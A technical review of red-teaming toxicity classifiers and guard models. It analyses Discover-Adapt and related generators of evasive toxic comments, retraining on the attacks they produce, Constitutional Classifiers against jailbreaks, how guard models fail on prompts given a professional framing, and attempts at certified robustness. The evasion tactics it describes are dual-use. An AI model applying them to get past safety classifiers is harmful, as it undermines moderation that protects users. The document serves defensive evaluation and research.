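| | Polyjuice | 35.1% ± 4.19 | 5.1% ± 1.54 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 26.2% ± 4.74 | 18.5% ± 3.56 | 3.6% ± 1.02 |
| Obscene | WordNet | 18.0% ± 0.00 | 34.0% ± 0.00 | 2.0% ± 0.00 |
| | Polyjuice | 47.8% ± 4.24 | 13.8% ± 2.44 | 0.8% ± 0.80 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 32.4% ± 5.43 | 17.6% ± 5.71 | 1.2% ± 0.98 |
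| Threat | WordNet | 12.0% ± 0.00 | 18.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
| | Polyjuice | 48.6% ± 3.10 | 13.2% ± 2.99 | 5.4% ± 1.80 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% ± 6.05 | 14.0% ± 5.73 | 2.6% ± 1.80 |

The researchers tried four more methods with identity attacks held out.

| Method | Got past Perspective | Had an identity attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 2.0% ± 0.00 | 12.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
| CLARE | 8.0% ± 0.00 | 16.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
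| Rewrite | 48.2% ± 6.03 | 7.4% ± 3.16 | 2.4% ± 2.15 |
| Self-Refine | 57.2% ± 5.74 | 3.8% ± 2.75 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |

No method fooled Perspective with an identity attack, the unseen harm type, more than 5.4% of the time. Polyjuice fooled Perspective about 30 percentage points more often than WordNet on average, but mostly with kinds of abuse already in the seeds. Self-Refine fooled Perspective most often, but never with an identity attack.

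Discover-Adapt has the highest joint rate for identity attacks, sexually explicit comments and insults. In an abstract of the same work on Google's research site, Lal and colleagues present this as an advantage over existing approaches, while the published paper stresses how low the rates are. Both descriptions fit the table. In a sample of 50, Discover-Adapt leads Polyjuice by between one and two comments for each of the three types.

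Some of the differences may also come from the language models used, because Polyjuice runs on the much older GPT-2. Rewrite is a fairer comparison for Discover-Adapt, since PaLM 2 wrote the comments for both. On identity attacks, Rewrite's joint rate was 2.4% and Discover-Adapt's was 5.0%, a similar gap of 2.6 percentage points.

### Why the new type and success rarely coincide

If comments containing the held-out type were as likely as others to get past Perspective, the joint rate would be close to the product of the two separate rates. For Discover-Adapt on identity attacks, that is 0.216 × 0.26, or 5.6%. Lal and colleagues do not make this comparison. The expected rates below are products of their published figures.

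| Held-out type | WordNet: expected, found | Polyjuice: expected, found | Discover-Adapt: expected, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 0.6%, 0.0% | 3.2%, 2.8% | 5.6%, 5.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 3.2%, 0.0% | 3.7%, 0.0% | 4.4%, 3.5% |
| Insult | 3.8%, 0.0% | 1.8%, 0.0% | 4.8%, 3.6% |
| Obscene | 6.1%, 2.0% | 6.6%, 0.8% | 5.7%, 1.2% |
| Threat | 2.2%, 0.0% | 6.4%, 5.4% | 3.0%, 2.6% |

All 15 joint rates are lower than expected, and so are those of the four methods in the smaller table. The gap is widest for obscenity. Perspective missed about 6% of the Polyjuice outputs the judge labeled obscene (0.8 out of 13.8), but about 55% of the rest. The difference was much smaller with threats held out, when Perspective missed 41% of the Polyjuice outputs the judge labeled as threats and 50% of the others.

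The likely reason is that a swear word makes a comment obscene but also helps the classifier detect it, whereas a threat or a sneer about a group of people can consist entirely of ordinary words. Being obscene and evading the classifier may therefore be close to incompatible. A writer could replace the swear word with an innuendo, but the judge might then no longer label the comment obscene.

Outputs that are no longer toxic could also produce a gap. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are harmless and all get past the classifier. Of the other 80, 30% get past it and 15% have the held-out type, independently of each other. Then 44 outputs pass, 12 have the type and 3.6 do both on average, although multiplying the overall rates predicts 5.3. The harmless outputs put the joint rate about a third below the prediction, without any effect of vocabulary.

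A loss of that size would be enough to explain the results for threats, where the three methods' joint rates add up to 8.0 points against an expected 11.6, but not those for obscenity, where they add up to 4.0 against an expected 18.4. Nobody can separate the two causes in these data because Lal and colleagues did not check whether the outputs that passed were still toxic.

Some of WordNet's zeros may be due to chance. With insults held out, eight of its 50 outputs got past Perspective and the judge found insults in 12, but no output did both. If the two outcomes were unrelated, there would still be no overlap about one time in eleven.

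### The judge's errors

Lal and colleagues tested the judge on CivilComments comments, half of which contained the harm type in question. If the judge made false positives and false negatives equally often, it would wrongly detect the type in a fixed share of comments without it. WordNet's rates are close to or below that share for every type except obscenity.

| Held-out type | Judge's accuracy | False positives if errors are even | WordNet outputs judged to have the type |
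|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 76.5% | 23.5% | 24% |
| Threat | 79.3% | 20.7% | 18% |
| Identity attack | 84.0% | 16.0% | 10% |
| Obscene | 85.1% | 14.9% | 34% |
| Sexually explicit | 85.6% | 14.4% | 16% |

According to the paper, WordNet produced diverse attacks for four of the five types. But for insults, a judge with these errors would still report close to 24% if WordNet had added no insults.

The judge's errors on insults may also be split unevenly between false positives and false negatives. With equal numbers of comments in the two groups, the two error rates must add up to 47%. The judge flagged insults in only 5.1% of Polyjuice's outputs, so few of those outputs can be false positives. If its false positive rate was also 5.1% in the accuracy test, it must have missed 42% of real insults. The published accuracy fits either a judge that flags too many comments as insults or one that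 misses nearly half of the real ones.

The comments in the accuracy test may have been easier to judge than the generated ones. Most CivilComments comments are harmless, and Lal and colleagues don't say whether the comments without a given harm type were toxic in some other way. A judge can rule out obscenity more easily in a polite remark about parking than in a furious comment that raters called toxic but not obscene. All the seeds in the experiment were toxic. This difference in difficulty could help explain the 34% for obscenity.

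Two methods can still be compared despite judge error if the judge's error rates are the same for both. The true gap is then the measured gap divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.53 for insults. WordNet's 18.9-point lead over Polyjuice would become 36 points. It is hard to believe that swapping synonyms adds insults to so many more comments, so the judge's error rates probably differ between the two methods' outputs.

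For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each attack method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that when two results are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can lead to a false claim about which is higher. Most of the joint rates in this experiment are nearly tied.

A model that judges its own writing may also favour it, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models do this in other evaluations. PaLM 2 did not label identity attacks indiscriminately, since it found few in the text it wrote with Rewrite and Self-Refine. But with Discover-Adapt it first named a harm type and then wrote text to fit it, so any error in how it identifies prejudice could affect both the writing and the judging.

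### The missing baseline

Scoring the 25 unaltered seeds would have shown how much each method added. Some raters may see an insult in a seed that lacks the "insult" label, and the judge may agree with them. If the judge found insults in five of the 25 seeds, the baseline would be 20%, and WordNet's 24% would be a gain of four points.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a baseline can greatly change how impressive an attack looks. They reached an 83% success rate by repeating unaltered requests to a chatbot. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Tests of a toxicity classifier do not need this repetition, because a fixed version gives the same comment the same score each time.

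EDA can serve as a rough baseline for identity attacks because it leaves most of each seed unchanged. The judge found identity attacks in 12% of EDA's outputs. The rates for Polyjuice, Rewrite and Self-Refine were all lower, while Discover-Adapt's was much higher, at 26%. Discover-Adapt therefore probably added identity attacks to some comments.

The other four types have only WordNet as a stand-in, and it is a worse one because a badly chosen synonym can change the meaning. Discover-Adapt never exceeds it:

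- sexually explicit: 14.1% against 16%
- insult: 18.5% against 24%
- obscene: 17.6% against 34%
- threat: 14.0% against 18%

So the evidence that Discover-Adapt reaches new harm types is largely limited to identity attacks, where half the names on PaLM 2's list described some form of prejudice.

The evaluation should also have tested the unaltered seeds on Perspective. In the identity-attack test, only one of EDA's 50 outputs got past Perspective, so it presumably caught nearly all the seeds too. WordNet's success rates were higher, at 12% to 20%, when the other harm types were held out. Those tests used different seeds, and Perspective may have missed some of them even without WordNet's changes.

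### Small samples and conflicting figures

In a sample of 50, each comment counts for two percentage points. A method that succeeds 5.8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no successes in 50 tries. WordNet's true success rate could therefore be above the highest rate in the table, despite its zeros.

WordNet probably produced exactly 50 outputs, since all its rates are multiples of 2%. Every sample would then contain the same 50 outputs, so its standard deviation of 0.00 does not make its results more certain. For the other methods, the standard deviation measures how much samples from one collection of outputs differ, not how much results would vary with new seeds or a second run of the generator.

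Discover-Adapt's identity-attack results come from the version that used five names per seed, which produced at most 125 outputs. A joint rate of 5% is therefore about six comments. If the outputs were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 2% to 10%, but it should be wider because five rewrites of one seed are likely to resemble one another.

The paper also has some internal conflicts:

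- The text puts WordNet's success rate below 10%, but the table gives 6% to 20%, and only the identity-attack figure is below 10%.
- The text ranks Polyjuice first for success across all methods and harm types. On identity attacks, Rewrite and Self-Refine both did better.
- The mean of ten samples of 50 must be a multiple of 0.2%. Seven of the means in the main table are not, including 8.1%, 31.5% and 35.1%. All seven are in the rows for sexually explicit comments and insults, so the researchers may have sampled those outputs differently.
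- Discover-Adapt has the same success rate and standard deviation, 21.6% ± 6.05, for identity attacks and for threats. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

None of these would turn 5% into 50%, so the main finding still holds, but they weaken any ranking that depends on a difference of two or three percentage points.

The seed about preferring Hitler, which Lal and colleagues label inconsistently, matters more. If it already contained an identity attack, it should not have been in that test, and the paper's main example of success did not reach a new harm type. The seed is one of 25, so it supplies about 4% of the outputs. If the judge called all of its rewrites identity attacks, the seed could account for four of Discover-Adapt's 26 points.

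### What "unseen" means in this test

The held-out type is missing only from the seeds and is not new to Perspective or PaLM 2. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which uses Perspective to measure the toxicity of chatbots' replies, lists six scores that Perspective returns. Five of them are for insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, which closely match the five types in the experiment.

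The experiment therefore tests whether a generator can move away from its starting examples, but not whether it can find a kind of abuse that is new to the classifier, which is the more serious danger for a developer. The joint rate is also hard to interpret. A generator could write an obscene comment every time and still score close to zero because Perspective is good at catching obscenity, so the low rates may reflect the classifier's strengths as well as the generators' limits.

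The measure also does not test whether outputs keep their seeds' harm types, a requirement of the formal task. In another respect it is stricter than the formal task, because with insults held out, a threat that gains an identity attack counts as a failure even though it meets the formal condition. Scoring each seed and output for all five harm types would have corrected both problems.

### No repeat with newer models

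Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Lal and colleagues found that Discover-Adapt's most common error was failing to follow the requested harm type, and current language models follow instructions far better than PaLM 2 did. A newer generator might therefore do much better, but the conflict between explicit words and a low toxicity score would remain.

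Related work measures things other than performance on an unseen harm type. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxicity classifiers with word substitutions and measured the loss of accuracy, without holding out a harm type. *Active Attacks* (2025) trains a generator to write varied prompts that draw harmful replies from chatbots, and reports that the generator still finds a range of harm categories when a different toxicity classifier supplies the reward. But category labels can be wrong. One of the paper's published prompts asks for an insulting sentence about a tourist with an injured wrist, but is labelled as sex-related crimes. A benchmark that counted that label as a new harm type would credit the generator with a kind of attack it had not written.

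Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which no one can rerun the experiment exactly. A new experiment would have to use another classifier, and researchers could correct the design at the same time.

### A better test

The target should be a downloadable classifier with a fixed version and a published threshold. Lal and colleagues do not report the threshold they used for Perspective. Ideally, researchers would train the classifier themselves, once with the held-out type in its training data and once without. Attacking the version trained without it would show whether a generator can find abuse that is new to the classifier. Comparing results on the two versions would show how much of a low joint rate comes from the classifier having been trained on that type.

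Researchers need about 590 independent outputs from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between joint rates of 5% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The simplest plan is to use 600 seeds and take one output per seed from each method. CivilComments has enough seeds, since 1,902 toxic comments remain in the validation set even with insults held out. All the methods should start from the same seeds, and Rewrite and Discover-Adapt should run on the same current language model.

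Before comparing methods, people should check the seeds both for toxicity and for the held-out type, since a seed that already contains the type can make any method look successful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study and found that fulfilling only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The classifier and the judges should then score the unaltered seeds alongside the methods' outputs.

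Each method also needs the same query budget, because extra tries per seed raise the success rate. For example, WordNet could send the classifier ten drafts per seed with different synonyms, and Discover-Adapt could send ten rewrites. Each method would then submit one draft per seed, and every query would count toward its budget. The draft with the lowest toxicity score may be harmless, so the classifier's scores cannot determine which submissions are attacks.

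Human annotators should make that decision. To measure the joint rate, they only have to read the submissions that get past the classifier. Using 600 seeds for each combination of three methods and two held-out types would produce 3,600 submissions. If two thirds passed and three annotators read each one, they would make 7,200 judgements. They should not know which method produced a text, and they should record whether it is toxic and which of the five harm types it contains. If they labelled the seeds in the same way, researchers could report both the held-out measure and the formal condition.

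*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a quality-control procedure worth copying. Outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before they started, and the researchers rechecked 90 of their assignments, agreeing with 95% of the verdicts on whether a reply was harmful. The study also warns against using a panel of automated judges instead, because on some kinds of request its judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

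An automated judge could still estimate how often the held-out type appears in all the outputs, including those that the classifier catches. Researchers would need a human-labelled sample from each method to correct the judge's estimates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 such labels to bring the width of the 95% interval below ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of judged texts. That is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 26% but far too coarse to distinguish joint rates of 2% and 5%, so people should label the successful attacks directly.

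Lee and colleagues also show how to use the labels efficiently. Researchers start with about ten texts that have the harm type and ten that don't, estimate the judge's two error rates, and then label more of whichever group contributes more uncertainty. For a rare harm type, that is usually the texts without it. If 10% of outputs have the type and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, about 174 of 200 labels should go to texts without it.

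## Retraining the classifier on generated attacks

Once developers have confirmed that a classifier misses certain toxic texts, they can add those texts to its training data. The retrained classifier will have its own weaknesses, so developers work in rounds, generating attacks, cleaning them up, retraining, and attacking the new version. The goal is a classifier that also catches attacks unlike those in its training data.

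### The retraining loop

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 texts and the classifier passes 2,000 of them (these numbers are invented). The success rate is 20% even if most of the 2,000 reuse a few patterns. Counting the distinct attacks in each harm type would reveal the repetition.

The next step is to verify the labels. A judge labels 1,200 of the texts toxic. If one in ten of these is harmless, 120 wrong labels enter the training data, and the classifier learns to flag similar comments. People who read a random 200 of the 1,200 would find about 20 such errors. The errors do more damage when they follow a pattern, such as when a judge mislabels harmless comments because they contain the word "you". People should also read some of the 800 discarded texts, because nothing else would show that the judge had rejected subtle attacks.

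Removing near-duplicates reduces the 1,200 attacks to 300. If the cutoff is too loose and 40 versions of one sentence remain, the classifier may learn the sentence pattern instead of the abuse, and then flag harmless text such as "All you deserve for writing that comment is warm applause". If the cutoff is too strict, the program may delete the only threat because it shares a template with an insult. Removing duplicates within each harm type avoids this. All rewrites of one seed should also go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier will do well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training texts.

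Of the 300 attacks, perhaps 240 are insults and six are threats. Copying each threat 40 times would equalise the counts without adding information, and the classifier could memorise the six sentences and still miss new threats. Generating more threats is better, and if that fails, the developer can limit the number of insults.

Changing the balance between toxic and harmless text in the training set shifts the classifier's scores. About 8% of CivilComments comments are toxic. In a training set that is half toxic, the odds of toxicity are 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 times as high, and a well-calibrated classifier will multiply the odds it gives each comment by about the same factor. A comment that used to score 0.20, which is odds of 0.25, will now have odds of about 2.9 and score about 0.74. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold again, using a sample of ordinary comments.

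After retraining, the developer needs to test the classifier on attacks from a method that contributed nothing to the training data. If the training attacks came from Discover-Adapt, the test could use rewrites from Polyjuice and comments that people wrote to fool the classifier. A classifier that has only learned one generator's style will catch new texts from that generator and miss attacks from other sources. The developer should compare the old and new versions at the same false-positive rate, since lowering the threshold also catches more attacks. The test should also include attacks from earlier rounds, because a classifier can stop catching old attacks as it learns to catch new ones.

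### Harmless look-alikes

A harmless look-alike resembles an attack but contains no abuse. For example, "I know which bus you need for the museum" is a look-alike for the threat "I know which bus you take home". A classifier retrained without such examples may treat any remark about someone's bus as a threat.

The risk is greatest for comments that mention minority groups. Suppose the training data has 1,000 comments that mention gay people and 280 of them are toxic, the same 28% that Borkan and colleagues found in CivilComments. Adding 720 identity attacks on gay people raises the toxic share to 1,000 out of 1,720, or 58%, so a mention becomes stronger evidence of toxicity. Keeping the share at 28% would take 1,851 new harmless comments that mention gay people, more than two for every attack. Jigsaw made a similar repair by adding harmless examples to Perspective's training data.

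An overall false-positive rate can hide the problem. If 2% of harmless comments mention a group and the false-positive rate on those comments rises from 5% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. So the developer has to measure the false-positive rate separately for each group, using harmless comments that mention it.

Retraining on attacks alone can raise a classifier's scores, which has an effect similar to lowering its threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) indicates how large this effect can be, although the study changed only the threshold and did not retrain the model. It tested a BERT classifier on 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements from ToxiGen, whose harmless statements are also about minority groups. At a threshold of 0.48, the published precision and recall imply that the classifier caught 86 toxic statements and flagged six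 harmless ones. At 0.13, the highest threshold that caught all 100 toxic statements, it flagged 59 harmless ones.

### What retraining gained and cost

Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained four classifiers on a mixture of three ordinary texts to every one altered by their word-substitution attack.

| Classifier and data | Accuracy on ordinary text, before and after | Accuracy on attacks, before and after |
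|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw comments | 94.9%, 88.7% | 0.0%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments | 94.5%, 83.6% | 0.0%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 82.9% | 0.2%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 86.5% | 0.0%, 58.9% |

The gain came with no loss of ordinary accuracy on ToxiGen, but with a large loss on the Jigsaw comments. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would be right 92.1% of the time, more often than either retrained model. RoBERTa's errors rose from 5.6% to 16.4% of comments. Missed toxic comments can account for at most 7.9 percentage points of the new error rate, so at least 8.5% of all comments were false alarms, compared with at most 5.6% before retraining.

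The researchers also tried switching off two of each classifier's attention heads, which requires no retraining. On the Jigsaw comments, this restored accuracy on attacks to 66.0% for BERT and 73.1% for RoBERTa, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, accuracy on attacks reached only 29% to 30%. Their explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on a single head, which the attack exploits, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads.

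A third approach, adversarial training with small gradient-guided changes to the words' numerical representations, preserved ordinary accuracy but was unstable on the Jigsaw data. RoBERTa classified 69.0% of attacks correctly after one pass through the data but 12.4% after the second. A developer who trained for a fixed number of passes could miss the better version.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga used one attack program throughout, so these gains are against a known method and do not show whether the retrained classifiers would resist irony or a new type of threat.

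### Rounds of human attacks

People attacked and repaired classifiers in rounds before language models could generate the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), researchers built a detector of offensive language in conversations, asked people to write offensive messages that it would label safe, trained a new detector on the messages that succeeded, and then repeated the process.

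The attackers' messages had less profanity than existing datasets and relied instead on figurative language, negation and knowledge of the world, all of which made existing classifiers fail. In this report's terms, the attackers moved from changing the wording to changing the tactic. Classifiers trained on these messages were harder to attack. They also did better when given the preceding conversation, provided their design made use of it. The researchers labelled messages only as offensive or safe, so they could not report whether later rounds reached new harm types.

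*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to hate speech, using trained annotators over four rounds. The annotators produced about 40,000 texts, including about 15,000 small alterations of other texts. About 54% were hateful, so the classifier also received thousands of harmless examples. Models trained on later rounds did better on the test sets and were harder for the annotators to fool. They may have been harder to fool partly because the annotators were running out of ideas, since a model can learn the habits of a small group of attackers without becoming safer against other attackers.

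In Sinha and colleagues' tests, training on imitations of human attacks also gave some protection against new human attacks. But the generators that fooled the classifier most often were not necessarily the most useful for training, so a developer cannot choose a generator by its attack success rate alone. Finding out how useful a generator is requires retraining a classifier on its output.

### Whether variety helps: the activation-steering study

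Deshpande and colleagues fine-tuned more than a hundred detectors on different sets of generated text and compared the results. They generated each set with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations. In the training data, they replaced the real examples of bad behaviour with steered ones and kept the real examples of good behaviour. For comparison, they trained one detector per behaviour on text from a model that they had only prompted to misbehave, after improving the prompt over four to six rounds.

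The main experiment tried 28 configurations for each of four behaviours, using four ways of calculating the vector and seven strengths. These are the results for the three behaviours other than toxicity, measured by AUC on real test data:

| Behaviour | Real data | Prompted data | Best steered data | Steered sets that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
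| Flattery | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |

In a further experiment, steering one layer of the model at a time to produce unfaithful answers beat prompting in 12 of 24 configurations. Overall, steering beat prompting in 41 of 136 configurations. The column for the best steered data makes steering look better than it is, because it reports the best of 28 attempts against a single prompted set. For hallucination, the winning margin is only 0.002.

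For toxicity, steering never beat prompting, and real data worked much better than either. The detector scored 0.926 with real data, 0.836 with prompted data and 0.814 with the best steered data. The labels may be part of the difficulty. Deshpande and colleagues counted a text as toxic if its toxicity score was at or above the dataset's 60th percentile, so the toxic examples may include many mild ones. Even so, the result gives a developer no reason to prefer steering for this task.

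The researchers then looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which generated sets would train good detectors. Each number below is the correlation between a property of the generated text and the detector's AUC. The combined scores are harmonic means, and the diversity measure is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct.

| Behaviour | Success | Coherence | Success and coherence | Success, coherence and diversity |
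|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | −0.57 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Flattery | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | −0.77 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Texts that showed the bad behaviour most strongly made worse training data in all four cases, probably because strong steering also damages the writing. Coherence was the best single predictor for toxicity, but for flattery, more coherent texts made worse training data. Adding diversity to the combined score raised its correlation with detector performance for every behaviour and made all four correlations positive. This is modest evidence that variety helps, since a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between detectors, and the diversity measure covers only wording.

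The researchers deliberately replaced the real examples with generated text. They expected that if they added it to the real data instead, nearly all the detectors would score about the same, because a strong model with good data can tolerate poor additions. A developer who adds attacks to a large training set can expect the same on an ordinary test set. Useful and useless attacks may give almost identical scores there, and the difference will appear only on new attacks.

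### Categories and transformations together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines writing text for a named category with rewriting existing text, two approaches that earlier sections treated separately. The classifiers, built at the AI company Anthropic, protect a chatbot against requests for help with weapons rather than detecting abusive comments, but the method of producing training data would work for either.

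It starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category and both harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers then translate these texts, paraphrase them or wrap them in known attack techniques, sometimes combining these methods, while keeping the meaning the same. A language model also reads descriptions of known attack techniques and uses them to write new attacks.

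The classifier learns about the harms covered by the categories, and the transformations determine how many disguised versions of each harm it is trained on. Like other rewriting that keeps the meaning, the transformations would not make up for a missing category, however many were used. The harmless categories and a separate pool of harmless text limit false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues tested some of these contributions and found that, at a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained with more transformations or more data. Removing the harmless categories made the classifiers less robust. These results are more direct evidence that varying the disguises helps than the correlations from activation steering are.

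In the full test, a chatbot with the classifiers blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without them. The test included 5,681 attacks that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training augmentations. But all of them targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covered new tactics for a known harm. The researchers had also chosen the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own attack dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

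The harmless categories matter because they help reduce false alarms. People spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours attacking an earlier version of the system without finding a single method that worked on all ten test questions, but that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the later version, the researchers greatly expanded the harmless categories, reset the thresholds and used more transformations. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unprotected chatbot. The increase was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions, which this classifier can mistake for harmful ones, much as a toxicity classifier can mistake harmless mentions of minority groups for toxic text.

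Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Deshpande and colleagues varied the number of harm types while keeping the number of training examples fixed. A developer could do this by training two copies of one classifier, the first on 1,000 confirmed insults and the second on 250 confirmed attacks from each of four harm types, with the same harmless texts for both. If training on more harm types helps, the second copy should catch more attacks of a fifth type at the same false-positive rate.

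### Guard models on newly written prompts

Public test sets can make a classifier look better than it is, because developers may have trained on the same prompts or very similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as research or a company security check.

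Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that a guard model's ability to generalise should count for more than its overall accuracy.

The two sets are not directly comparable, though, because all but ten of the new prompts are harmful, whereas 500 of the public ones are harmless. A model that lets nearly everything through does well on harmless prompts. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts, which allows a rough correction. The last two columns are ranges because it is unknown how many of the harmless new prompts each model got right.

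| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop survives the correction, at between 53 and 62 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's drop of 26 points nearly vanishes, because it missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 was consistent too, but only in the sense that it got about half of the harmful prompts right each time. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, but the accuracy figures fit the smaller total.)

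Training on the public prompts could explain Qwen3Guard's result, but so could the change of style, and Young acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two. With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about eight points. Some labels are also debatable. One published example of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but an operator with a different policy might count some of the "misses" as correct.

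Developers retraining a classifier should keep some attacks out of every training round and never publish them, because a held-out set is no longer a useful test once it enters someone's training data.

### What a finite set of attacks cannot prove

Suppose a retrained classifier catches all 100 attacks in a new test. If these are a random sample of the attacks it will face, the developer can be 95% confident that it will miss no more than about 3% of future attacks, since a classifier with a 3% miss rate would catch 100 in a row about one time in twenty. With 1,000 attacks and no misses, the limit falls to 0.3%. A larger test would lower the limit further but never to zero, and the limit does not apply to attacks from a different source.

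Kezins and colleagues looked for a stronger kind of guarantee, one that covers every point in a region instead of a sample. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Like Perspective, each turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the score. The researchers collected these lists for 10,000 toxic ToxiGen statements and drew boxes around them. A box gives each number hᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. With weights wᵢ and a constant b, the lowest possible sum in the box is

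z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

The squashing function σ increases with the sum, so σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier catches every point in the box, including untested ones.

Suppose a text is represented by two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. The first number lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. The lowest sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.48, so the box fails because the classifier would miss a text at that corner.

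All three classifiers failed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A failed box does not prove that an attack exists, since there may be no text that produces the numbers at its worst corner, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn such a point back into words. But some of the toxic statements they had used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These are real misses, and any box that contains one is bound to fail, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 statements would have been enough to find them. The Llama classifier had earlier caught all 100 toxic statements in its test, so a small test can miss such failures.

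The researchers also fitted bell curves to the toxic statements' scores and calculated how much of each curve lay above the threshold. This was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at its lower threshold, but at that threshold it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless statements. These percentages describe the fitted curves, which may not match real text. In the tests, BERT caught 86% of the toxic statements and Llama caught 100%, both well above the percentages from the curves.

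Even a box that passed would give a limited guarantee. The calculation covers only the last layer, so it cannot show that the rest of the network will place a new toxic text inside the box. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic statements. The boxes also reflect the harms in the statements used to draw them, and nearly all of ToxiGen's toxic statements are identity attacks. A developer who wanted a guarantee about threats would first have to collect a varied set of threats.
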